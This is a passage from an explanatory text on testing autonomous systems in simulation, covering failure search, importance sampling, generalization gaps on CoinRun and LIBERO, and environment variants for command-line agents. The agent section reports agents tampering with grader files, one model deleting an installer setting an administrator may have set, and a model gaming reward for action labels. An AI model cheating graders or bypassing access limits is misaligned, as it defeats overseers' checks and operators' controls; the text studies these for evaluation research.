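Over six searches, this combination found an average of 247 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 76 for searches that used only the detailed simulator. But the fast simulator can miss failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one, 20% failed.

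*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures during the run. A learning program controls part of the environment and chooses each move in response to what has happened so far, aiming for failures that are also likely. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a ship with a collision-avoidance system. The program steers several other ships by choosing their next waypoints. Manufacturers may hide a component's inner workings, so the program receives only the data that each component's interface exposes, and the researchers gave it a memory of earlier observations to compensate. They report that the trained program also worked in different encounters, and that they could make it effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

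A system that survives the hardest scenarios can still fail easier ones, so a search of hard scenarios that finds no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call a car "rational" if surviving the hardest scenarios means it will also survive easier ones. They tested eight openly available driving systems for this property and for a related kind of consistency, and most fell short. The hospital robot might likewise cope with a crowd, where it slows down, but hit a single visitor at full speed.

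### Deciding whether a searched failure is realistic

An optimizer rewarded for collisions will cause them by any means the simulator allows. It may have a visitor leap out from behind a door half a metre in front of the robot. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating critical tests ignore what the vehicle can physically do, and so lead to "unjustified rejections" of systems for collisions that no engineer could have prevented.

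One remedy is to count only the collisions that the system could have avoided. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, trained an adversary car that earns a bonus for a collision only if it kept a safe distance when it began its maneuver. For two cars in the same lane, with the tested car behind, that distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2b} + v_f\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

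where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $b$ is how hard both can brake, $\tau$ is the follower's reaction time and $d_{\min}$ is a minimum gap. The researchers set $b$ to 5 metres per second squared, $\tau$ to 0.2 seconds and $d_{\min}$ to 5 metres. Automatic rules then examined each collision and discarded it if, for instance, the adversary had cut in too close or run into the tested car from behind.

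After training the adversary, Humeniuk and colleagues used a second search to choose new starting positions and speeds for replaying its successful attacks. With the same budget of 4,000 steps, the two stages together found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. They sorted roughly 200 distinct failures for each of two driving programs into about 12 patterns. An earlier adversary, rewarded for every collision, found fewer valid failures than a search over fixed sequences of moves that could not react to the tested car.

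The verdict of "valid" depends heavily on the reaction time. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres, which a car covers in 0.4 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, it would give 42.5 metres. If the adversary cuts in 15 metres ahead and the cars collide, the tested car is at fault under the shorter reaction time and the adversary under the longer one. The shorter time may be reasonable for a computer, but using it doesn't show that other drivers often cut in so closely.

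How likely the generated scenarios are in real life is a separate question, and researchers have approached it in two ways. They can build realism into the reward, as Sitorus and colleagues do when they discourage their adversary ships from changing course abruptly, or they can compare the finished scenarios with real events. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public collection that its developers generated partly by search, with 282 real collisions involving self-driving cars in California. It was raining in 49% of the simulated collisions and 5% of the real ones. Pedestrians were involved in 10% of the simulated collisions and in one of the real ones.

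The figure for rain is high because DeepScenario used two kinds of weather, sunny and rainy, about equally often. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) observes that simulation testers generally choose scenario parameters themselves rather than basing them on crash records. The California figures are also an imperfect standard, because they depend on when and where the companies chose to test.

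Each simulated rainy collision can be realistic even if the proportion of rainy collisions is wrong. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi therefore also measured how much each simulated collision differed from the real ones, and found the two sets similar. But they could compare only five broad attributes, such as the weather, the lighting and the type of collision, so they couldn't tell whether the other driver behaved like a person.

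Unlikely scenarios can also be worth keeping because they can expose real faults. Paracosm's pedestrians moved at 2 to 10 metres per second, and the top of that range is the pace of an Olympic sprinter. If the car hits a pedestrian running that fast because nobody could have stopped in time, the engineers learn little, but if the network failed to recognize the pedestrian as a person, it may also miss somebody walking. Even collisions that no system could avoid may be worth keeping. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi mention a study that removed them as meaningless, but say they can still be relevant to testing.

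Testers can often find out whether a failure depends on unusual conditions by making the scenario more ordinary and running it again. Suppose a search finds that the hospital robot touches a visitor when six beds line the corridor, the lights are on emergency power and two people cross in front of it at once. The testers restore the normal lighting and then remove the beds, and the robot still fails each time. They discover that it loses track of one person whenever another walks in front, which happens every day during visiting hours. If restoring the lighting had stopped the failure, the makers could have given it a lower priority, though a hospital might still want to know about it.

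### From failures to a failure rate

Suppose a search runs a later version of the robot in 200 scenarios and the robot fails in 40. This 20% is not an estimate of how often the robot will fail in deliveries, because the optimizer proposed many of the scenarios for their resemblance to earlier failures. It depends on how well the search worked and how long it stayed near the failures it found. If the search spends another 200 runs around the same fault and the robot fails in all of them, the share rises to 60% although the robot hasn't changed.

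In SimFusion's pedestrian scenario, Sorokin and colleagues ran the search six times with the detailed simulator, using the same car and the same settings. The share of failing tests ranged from 10% to 39%, with an average of 20%. When they used both simulators, the average was 60%. None of these figures estimates how often the car would endanger a pedestrian on a road.

The number of failures is also a poor guide to the number of faults. Sorokin and colleagues ran a third kind of search, which used a learned model to predict results and skipped the simulation when the prediction was clear. In the pedestrian scenario, this search found an average of 164 failures, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. But when the researchers grouped all the failures by type, the search had found only 11% of the types, while the detailed simulator had found 60%.

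The makers can recover a failure rate if they know how much more often each condition came up in testing than it does in hospitals. They give every run a weight, which is the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests. Suppose they deliberately put emergency lighting in 20% of their 200 scenarios, although hospitals use it during only 1% of deliveries, and draw everything else at its natural rate:

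| Lighting | Share of tests | Share of deliveries | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 20% | 1% | 0.05 | 40 | 30 |
| Any other | 80% | 99% | 1.2375 | 160 | 10 |

The robot again fails in 40 of 200 runs, but the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{30 \times 0.05 + 10 \times 1.2375}{200} \approx 6.9\%.$$

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In general, if the testers draw $n$ scenarios from a distribution $q$ instead of $D$, and $f(s_i)$ is 1 when the robot fails in scenario $s_i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

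$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i)\,\frac{p_D(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

The makers get 40 variants with emergency lighting instead of the two they could expect from plain random sampling, and they still get a fair estimate of the overall rate.

The formula requires $q$, which an ordinary search doesn't supply. Each batch depends on the results of the one before, so it is hard to calculate how probable a given scenario was. A practical solution is for the makers to use the search only to learn that emergency lighting is dangerous. They then draw a new random sample, raising the share of scenarios with emergency lighting by a known amount, and reweight only that sample.

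Reweighting works badly when a condition is rarer in the tests than in actual use. If the makers include a condition in 1% of their tests and hospitals encounter it in 20% of deliveries, each run with that condition has a weight of 20. Two hundred scenarios would contain about two of those runs, and a single failure among them would add ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that the makers never sampled. Suppose that 10% of deliveries cross a wet floor but every simulated floor was dry. The weight for wet floors would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there would be no runs to apply it to. The 6.9% would then describe only the 90% of deliveries on dry floors. The failure rate over all deliveries could be anywhere from 6.2%, if the robot never fails on a wet floor, to 16.2%, if it always does. The makers can calculate this range only because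 they know that wet floors exist and how common they are. They could not have done the same for the steel lift doors before someone reported them, because they did not know that the doors existed or how common they were.

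## Testing whether a system has overfitted to its scenarios

The makers of the hospital robot can now generate as many simulated hospitals as their computers can run. To find out whether the robot has overfitted, they have to set aside some hospitals that neither they nor the robot will see before the test, then compare its success in familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

### Splitting the scenarios three ways

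The robot learns in the training scenarios, and the team uses the validation scenarios to choose between versions. The final test scenarios are held out, which means neither the robot nor its developers have used them or received feedback from them. The team runs its chosen version on these scenarios and reports the result. If the team changes the robot in response, it needs new test scenarios for the next version.

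Suppose the makers have 40 floor plans and a thousand arrangements of beds, people and lighting for each. If they divide the 40,000 scenarios at random into training, validation and final test sets, every floor plan will almost certainly appear in all three, and a robot that has memorized the floor plans will pass. They should divide the floor plans themselves, with perhaps 24 for training, eight for validation and eight for the final test. The same applies to anything else that scenarios share, so two floors scanned from one real hospital belong in the same set.

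The makers can also hold out a whole kind of scenario. For example, they might save scenarios with visitors who walk towards the robot for the final test, and use none in training or validation. Repeating this for other kinds would show which ones the robot can handle without practice, but they would have to retrain the robot each time.

The generalization gap is performance on familiar scenarios minus performance on unseen scenarios of comparable difficulty:

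$$G = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{train}}}[J(\pi, s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_{\text{test}}}[J(\pi, s)].$$

Its size depends on how unfamiliar the test scenarios are. A later version of the robot, trained in 24 generated buildings, might give these results:

| Test scenarios | What is new to the robot | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training scenarios again | Nothing | 95% | – |
| The same buildings with new random seeds | Positions of beds and people | 93% | 2 points |
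| New buildings from the same generator | Floor plans | 84% | 11 points |
| Buildings scanned from real hospitals | Floor plans and the rules that produced them | 71% | 24 points |

A team that tested only with new seeds would report a gap of two points.

### What a new seed leaves unchanged

A generator derives its random choices from a number called a seed. Changing the seed changes only what the generator is set up to vary. If it varies only the traffic in one simulated town, a thousand new seeds give a self-driving car a thousand traffic situations at the same junctions. A car that has learned where those junctions are will do well in these tests but not in another town.

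Much of the early evidence on how familiarity inflates scores comes from video games. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. Each seed gives one level. They trained two neural networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, with the same amount of practice for each set, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. These are some of the success rates, averaged over five training runs:

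| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 99.5% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 90.2% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 89.2% | 87.6% |

With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points. At 16,000 levels, the larger network's gap had almost vanished. The smaller network's gap fell to less than two points, but about a third of that reduction came from lower success on the training levels. Evaluators should therefore report the training and test success rates along with the gap.

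*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on familiar and new levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, where they had to complete each level to reach the next. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the levels came in random order.

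All these tests used new levels from the same generator. In CoinRun, the generator always put the coin at the far right, so an agent could succeed by learning to run to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested for this by moving the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Testing on more levels from the original generator could not have shown that the agent was ignoring the coin.

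In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A player that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because a character moving right often runs into the coin. Without that comparison, a reader might conclude that the agent looked for the coin more than half the time.

Surprisingly little variation in training was enough to solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could collect coins placed anywhere.

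A new generator is an even stronger test, because it also changes features that nobody thought to vary. The CoinRun paper cites an earlier study in which Justesen and colleagues found that agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels. For the hospital robot, the equivalent of human-designed levels would be buildings scanned from real hospitals.

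### Separating overfitting from difficulty

The robot's 24-point drop in scanned hospitals could mean that it relies on features of the generated ones, or that scanned hospitals have narrower corridors and longer routes. The makers can separate these explanations by training a second copy of the robot in the scanned buildings and testing both copies in both sets:

| | Tested in generated buildings | Tested in scanned buildings |
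|---|---|---|
| Trained in generated buildings | 95% | 71% |
| Trained in scanned buildings | 79% | 89% |

Each copy does better than the other in the buildings it knows, by 16 and 18 points. The average, 17 points, is the advantage of familiarity. The scanned buildings are also harder: averaged over the two copies, success is 80% there and 87% in the generated ones. The original drop splits exactly into these parts:

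$$24 = 17 + 7.$$

If the second copy had scored only 72% in the scanned buildings after training there, the difficulty of those buildings would have been the more likely explanation, although the training could also have gone badly. The second copy is only for measurement. If the makers decide to ship it, they need new buildings for its final test.

If training a second copy costs too much, the makers can instead match the difficulty of familiar and unfamiliar scenarios. They can compare routes with the same length, corridor widths and number of people, or copy a familiar scenario and change one thing, such as the color of the walls. They shouldn't define difficulty by how often the robot fails, because a robot that has overfitted to white walls would fail in green wards, which would then be classed as difficult, and the comparison would hide the overfitting.

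The robot's makers can change a feature that should not matter, such as the color of the ward's walls. A porter would find the green ward just as easy, so a large drop in the robot's performance there suggests that it relies on the color. The makers can also change something that should matter and see whether the robot's behavior changes. If they remove the load and the robot still drives to the ward with an empty tray, it is probably repeating a learned routine.

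### Robot arms and the LIBERO benchmark

Researchers have recently applied such checks to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects such as bowls and bottles. The standard tests use four suites of ten tasks each, and success rates above 90% are common.

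Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard test tasks are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in where the objects start. They built variants that change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the surroundings or the task itself. When objects changed position, the success rates of two of three leading models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from above 90% to zero. The third, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time in one suite.

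Zhou and colleagues also made changes that should have altered the arm's behavior. When they removed the target bottle, a model still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, it picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters produced nearly the same movement. These demonstrations are qualitative, but they are hard to attribute to the difficulty of the new task, because difficulty alone would not explain why a model reaches for a bottle that isn't there.

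Some low scores on LIBERO-PRO have other causes, however. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, examined a set of its tests that move the target object by 7 to 35 centimetres, and compared their own model with π0.5. Both models attempted 200 runs at each distance. These are the results for movement along one side of the table:

| Target moved by | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 96.5% |
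| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

Most of RageVLA's sharp drop in success between 28 and 35 centimetres comes from the test. Singh and Kanjilal estimate that at 35 centimetres the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other five, RageVLA succeeds 83% of the time. The published rates imply that it also succeeded in six of the runs they called impossible, so their cutoff was slightly too strict. π0.5 scores zero even in the feasible tasks. Its decline at shorter distances can't be due to impossible tasks either, since another model completed most of the tasks at those distances.

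Singh and Kanjilal found a different fault in the tests that change the task. LIBERO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which LIBERO-PRO leaves unchanged. Many testing programs therefore give the model the old instruction but check whether it has achieved the new goal, so a model could fail by doing what it was told. In an independent re-evaluation that they cite from an online discussion thread, π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. Even with the fault fixed, these tests change the task, so they don't produce variants in the sense used for the hospital robot.

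In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change and found the largest drops in success when they moved the camera or started the arm in another pose. They then retrained one model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which makes it the closest thing in the study to the second copy of the hospital robot. Its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, close to the 97.6% it had scored in unaltered scenes before retraining, so most of the loss from moving the camera came from unfamiliarity. With a changed starting pose, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Those scenarios may be hard for this kind of model, or the added training may have been unsuitable, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

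A model can also seem robust to a change because it largely ignores the input being changed. Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' success by only about 25 points on average, less than most other changes did, and one OpenVLA-OFT model lost under 16. Fei and colleagues then gave that model blank instructions. Its success on the object-picking suite hardly changed, because it was relying on the scene and largely ignoring the words. When they asked for a different object in the same scene and changed the goal to match, its success fell nearly to zero.

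Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs. Two changes together reduced success more than the product of their separate effects would predict, so testing each factor alone would have made the model look more robust than it was.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched every altered run with an unaltered run of the same task and seed. It tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths, for 93,800 runs in all. Success rates were 79–97% without disturbance and 40–63% with it. The ranking of the models also changed. CogACT scored slightly below AVA-VLA in undisturbed runs (94% against 95%) but well above it in disturbed ones (58% against 50%).

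Using several models helps to show whether a disturbance is hard for any model. Blocking part of the camera's view left all seven with less than half of their normal success rate. The blocked view may have hidden information that any model needs, though all seven could also share a weakness. With irrelevant text added to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.4% of its normal success rate and AVA-VLA did little better, while the other five kept roughly 60–73%. The task was clearly still possible, so the two collapses reflect something about those models. The two models may have overfitted to the form of the training instructions, or they may be bad at picking out the relevant part of a text.

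More recent models do better on some of these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its own model scored 98.2% in unaltered scenes and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 scored roughly 86%. But π0.5 scored 63% in LIBERO-MOR's disturbed runs, and it averages about 21% on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions. The researchers may not all have used the same trained copy of π0.5, but much of the difference probably comes from how each test alters the scenes. "Robust" means little for such a model unless the reader knows what the testers changed and by how much.

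### Training in randomized scenarios

Domain randomization means training a system across randomly altered simulations so that it relies less on any one of them. If the walls change color in every run, the hospital robot can't use their color to recognize a corridor. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, state the assumption behind the method. Let $\phi$ stand for all the settings that distinguish one environment from another, and $P_{DR}$ for the distribution that the trainers draw them from. The assumption is

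$$P_{DR}(\phi_{\text{real}}) > 0,$$

which says that the real environment is one of those that training could have produced. (For settings on a continuous scale, the condition applies to a small region around the real values.) It fails for the hospital with steel lift doors, because no setting in the simulator produces them. Even when it holds, the robot may have seen so few similar environments in training that it learned nothing useful from them.

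Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on 132,610 runs, which they generated from LIBERO's 50 human demonstrations of each task. They moved and turned the objects at random, carried tasks into other rooms and onto other tables, and reworded the instructions. RageVLA succeeded in about 58% of LIBERO-PRO's swapped layouts, compared with 21% for π0.5. But they did not vary the objects' colors and textures, and in the suite of longer tasks, RageVLA succeeded only 45% of the time when objects looked different, compared with 92% for π0.5.

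Random placement during training could have produced the swapped layouts, so RageVLA's 58% shows how well it handles new examples of a kind of change it had trained on. Singh and Kanjilal work for the company that built the model, trained each size of it only once, and gave it a separate component that locates objects, so the gain over π0.5 can't be credited to randomization alone.

Randomizing over too wide a range can make a system overly cautious. Suppose the hospital robot can't sense how slippery a floor is, and its training includes floors as slick as ice, which no hospital has. The robot can safely travel at 1.5 metres per second on an ordinary floor and cover a 400-metre route in about four and a half minutes. On ice it would have to slow to 0.4 metres per second and take almost 17 minutes. If training penalizes collisions heavily enough, the robot will learn to drive at the lower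 speed everywhere and miss the fifteen-minute limit even on ordinary floors. A robot that could sense the floor's grip would have to slow down only on the slick floors.

Experiments give some indirect evidence that training on more variety can lower performance. RageVLA scored 96% in LIBERO's standard scenes, a little below the best models trained only on those scenes. In CoinRun, the smaller network's success rate on its own training levels fell from 99.5% to about 90% as the number of levels grew, while the larger network's rate hardly changed, so a system with more capacity may be able to handle more variety. Neither experiment deliberately widened the ranges to find when performance would suffer. The hospital robot's trainers could test this by starting with narrow ranges and widening them step by step while tracking the robot's success in ordinary hospitals.

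### Ranking candidates before trying them in reality

Trainers who use domain randomization have to decide which features to randomize, how strongly and how often, and each combination of choices produces a different controller. Leibovich and colleagues looked for a way to pick the best controller without testing them all. They trained 60 versions of a controller for an arm that picks up a small cube, three for each of 20 randomization settings. Testing one version on the real arm took over an hour.

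Their method gives each version two scores. The *simulation score* $s$ is its performance in simulated scenes whose textures, lighting and other attributes come from a set kept out of training. The *familiarity score* $r$ measures how typical the activity inside the version's neural network is when it processes real camera images. The researchers fit a probability model to the network's activity on its own training images, then calculate how probable its activity on the real images is under that model. They need only about a hundred real images, taken while a scripted robot arm does the task, and can reuse them for every version.

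They rescale each score so that the worst version gets 0 and the best gets 1, and multiply the two:

$$\text{VSDR}_i = \frac{s_i - \min s}{\max s - \min s} \times \frac{r_i - \min r}{\max r - \min r}.$$

An invented example with three versions shows the effect:

| Version | Success in held-out simulation | Familiarity (average log-probability) | Rescaled scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −50 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 |
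| B | 80% | −20 | 0.67 and 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% | −10 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 |

A does best in simulation, but real images are unfamiliar to it, so the method ranks B first. The scores are relative to the other versions being compared. Adding a much worse version D, with 10% success and a familiarity of −60, raises C's product from zero to about 0.63, just behind B's 0.70, although C hasn't changed.

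To check the rankings, Leibovich and colleagues had every version attempt 49 real grasps, then repeated the exercise, which took about 130 robot hours. The versions' success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. They varied details of the method to produce 225 rankings, and compared these with the real results. The combined score ranked the versions better than the simulation score alone in 87% of cases, and better than the familiarity score alone in 86%.

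The gain over the simulation score averaged 53% when the validation scenes were not randomized and 5% when they were heavily randomized. The simulation score predicted the real ranking better as the scenes grew more varied, so the real images added less. This is encouraging for varied validation, but all 225 comparisons involve the same 60 controllers and one simple task.

The best of 60 controllers could still drop the cube half the time, so a good rank does not mean that a controller is good enough to use. The images also can't show every difference that matters. Leibovich and colleagues randomized only what the camera sees. Even if the real table looks just like the simulated ones, a controller could lose its grip because the real cube is more slippery than the simulated one.

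## Varying the environments of software agents

The simulated cube could only approximate the grip of a real one. Software agents are easier to test realistically, because an agent that edits files and runs commands can use the same operating system and programs in the test as it will at work. Testers usually put both in a container, a package of software with its own files and settings, isolated from the rest of the computer. They can copy a container, alter the copy and delete it after the run.

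The agents discussed here are built on language models. An agent's environment includes the files it can read, the tools it can call, the format those tools accept, and the permissions that limit its use of files and tools. It can also include people, such as customers, whom testers often simulate with a second language model. Any of these can change while the task stays the same. For example, an administrator may make a folder read-only, or a customer may forget to mention an order number.

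The hospital robot's makers could list eight factors because every delivery involves corridors, people and usually a lift. Such a list is harder to write for command-line agents, which may count error messages in one task and train a statistical model in the next. A change that ruins one of these tasks may not affect the other.

### Finding an assumption and breaking it

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, avoid this problem by taking the factors from successful runs. Their program, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), treats a task as an instruction, an environment and a grader (a script that checks the result). AGNI changes only the environment, so it produces variants in the strict sense.

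In the simplest example, an agent saves its output in a folder called /workspace. The instruction doesn't specify that the folder accepts new files, but the successful run depended on it. AGNI can make the folder read-only. The agent can still complete the task by restoring write access and then saving the file.

AGNI builds such variants in seven steps, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, does the work that requires a language model:

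1. Run GPT-5.5 on the original task eight times, and keep the task if at least one run succeeds.
2. Compare the runs with a reference solution and list what they took for granted.
3. Propose changes that would make one of these assumptions false, and drop duplicates and impractical ideas.
4. Build the altered environment and write a solution adapted to it.
5. Run both solutions there, and keep the variant only if the adapted one passes and the original one fails.
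6. Run GPT-5.5 eight times in the altered environment without telling it about the change, and require at least one success.
7. Read these runs step by step. Reject the variant if any run passed without adapting to the change, or if any run tried to cheat.

Step 5 removes two kinds of useless variant. If the adapted solution fails, the task may have become impossible, as when a delivery due in fifteen minutes depends on a lift that takes twenty. If the original solution still passes, the change doesn't matter to that strategy. Step 6 is necessary because whoever wrote the adapted solution knew about the change, but an agent might have no way of discovering it.

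Cheating here means getting past the grader without doing the task, such as by tampering with the files that the grader inspects. AGNI rejects any variant in which GPT-5.5 was seen trying to cheat, even if the attempt failed. This protects the scores from one source of error, but the remaining variants are therefore of little use for measuring how often agents cheat when they meet an obstacle. Other models may also find ways to cheat that GPT-5.5 did not try.

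The grader also can't determine whether the agent was entitled to remove the obstacle. In one variant, the agent has to repair a package installer, and AGNI has added a setting that stops the installer from looking for packages online. One model passed by deleting the setting. On a company's server, an administrator might have put it there to keep out unvetted software. Similarly, whether an agent should restore write access to a read-only folder depends on why somebody removed that access. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task by violating operational constraints, and they suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access limits. Until such environments exist, testers who use these variants should write down which workarounds they would accept from an employee.

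### What the changes cost seven models

Singh and colleagues applied AGNI to three existing collections of command-line tasks and selected 140, 118 and 87 pairs of original and altered tasks. Seven models tried each task five times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, before and after the change:

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
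| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

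Every model did worse on every set. As in the video games, a small drop can reflect a low initial success rate. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell by only 14 points, but that was two thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini fell by 29 points, which was less than 40% of its successes.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the other six models is not quite fair, though it's hard to say which side it favors. GPT-5.5 had solved every retained variant at least once, which raises its scores, but the changes target assumptions that AGNI found in GPT-5.5's own runs, which may lower them. The changes also affected the other models, which used the altered component in at least 90% of their runs. Comparisons among those six models seem safer. For example, on Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and 13 points worse after them.

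As with the scanned hospitals, part of the drop comes from difficulty, since even an agent that knew about the read-only folder would have an extra step to do. To separate this from the cost of discovering the change, Singh and colleagues ran a third version of the Endless Terminals tasks in which the instruction states what has changed but not what to do about it. They then calculated how much of the loss this recovers:

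$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{altered}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{altered}}}.$$

The average over the seven models was 71.7%, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Applying this average to the mean scores would raise success in the altered environments from 53% to about 75%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and work out what it meant, and the rest came from difficulties that remained once the model had that information.

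The GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 agents both recognized something unexpected in about 80% of their runs, according to a GPT-5.5-based judge that labelled each step. GPT-5.5 then switched to a strategy that worked around the obstacle in 77.5% of runs, and Grok-4.20 did so in 47.1%. Grok-4.20 was also much more likely to repeat a method that had already failed.

Even the strongest model sometimes noticed a problem without finding its cause. In one variant, the log files used a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noted that the zero counts looked suspicious, repeated the search and reported zero anyway. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts.

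### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for runs that succeed. They compared three sets of 8,000 training tasks and tested the results on Endless Terminals tasks kept out of training:

| Training tasks | Success on original tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
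| 8,000 unaltered tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 unaltered tasks and altered versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 4,000 unaltered tasks and altered versions of the same ones | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Training on unaltered tasks added about 21 points on the original tests and only 4 on the altered ones. Replacing half of those tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on the altered tests and barely lowered it on the original ones.

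AGNI wrote the changes for both training and testing, so the improvement resembles a game-playing agent's improvement on new levels from the same generator. Singh and colleagues also tested the models on TB-Lite, a different source of tasks, though AGNI again wrote the changes. Success on the altered versions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Training the model to label the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or verifying, produced a larger improvement, raising success on the altered Endless Terminals tasks to 37.9%. The model was then rewarded for attempting new fixes after it had labelled an action as diagnosis or revision. It learned to follow most failures with one of these labels, but its success fell to 25.1%, and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%. Evaluators who grade how an agent works as well as what it achieves could easily make the same mistake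 if they give credit for labels like these.

### Why the drop is not a forecast

AGNI keeps a change to the environment only if it breaks the reference solution and GPT-5.5 can still recover. It discards harmless changes and impossible ones, both of which occur in deployment, so the 30.7-point drop on Endless Terminals doesn't measure how much worse a company's agent will do at work.

Suppose that an agent has the average success rates from that set. Of every hundred jobs, 90 involve no change that matters, 8 involve a change like AGNI's, and 2 are impossible because of a change. Its success rate would be

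$$0.90 \times 84.1\% + 0.08 \times 53.4\% + 0.02 \times 0\% \approx 80\%.$$

The agent loses about 4 points. The loss could be far smaller or larger at other frequencies, and if several changes came at once, the agent might do worse on each affected job than expected from AGNI's figures. Singh and colleagues say their failure rates apply only to these curated tests, which make one change at a time.

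GPT-5.5 rated how plausible each change was, and 72% scored 4 or 5 out of 5. A 4 means that the change is recognizable from real deployments. The ratings don't measure how often an agent will meet such a change, and no person checked them. A company would need its own records to estimate the frequencies. Without them, it can still use the variants to find weaknesses and compare versions of an agent, just as it can with failures found by a search.

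### Corrupting what the agent is told

AGNI's changes often produce an error message or another visible sign. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the information an agent receives, which can be wrong without producing any error. It alters one of four sources at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. In each source, it removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or introduces a mistake. It applies each of the resulting twelve kinds of change to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across several software applications.

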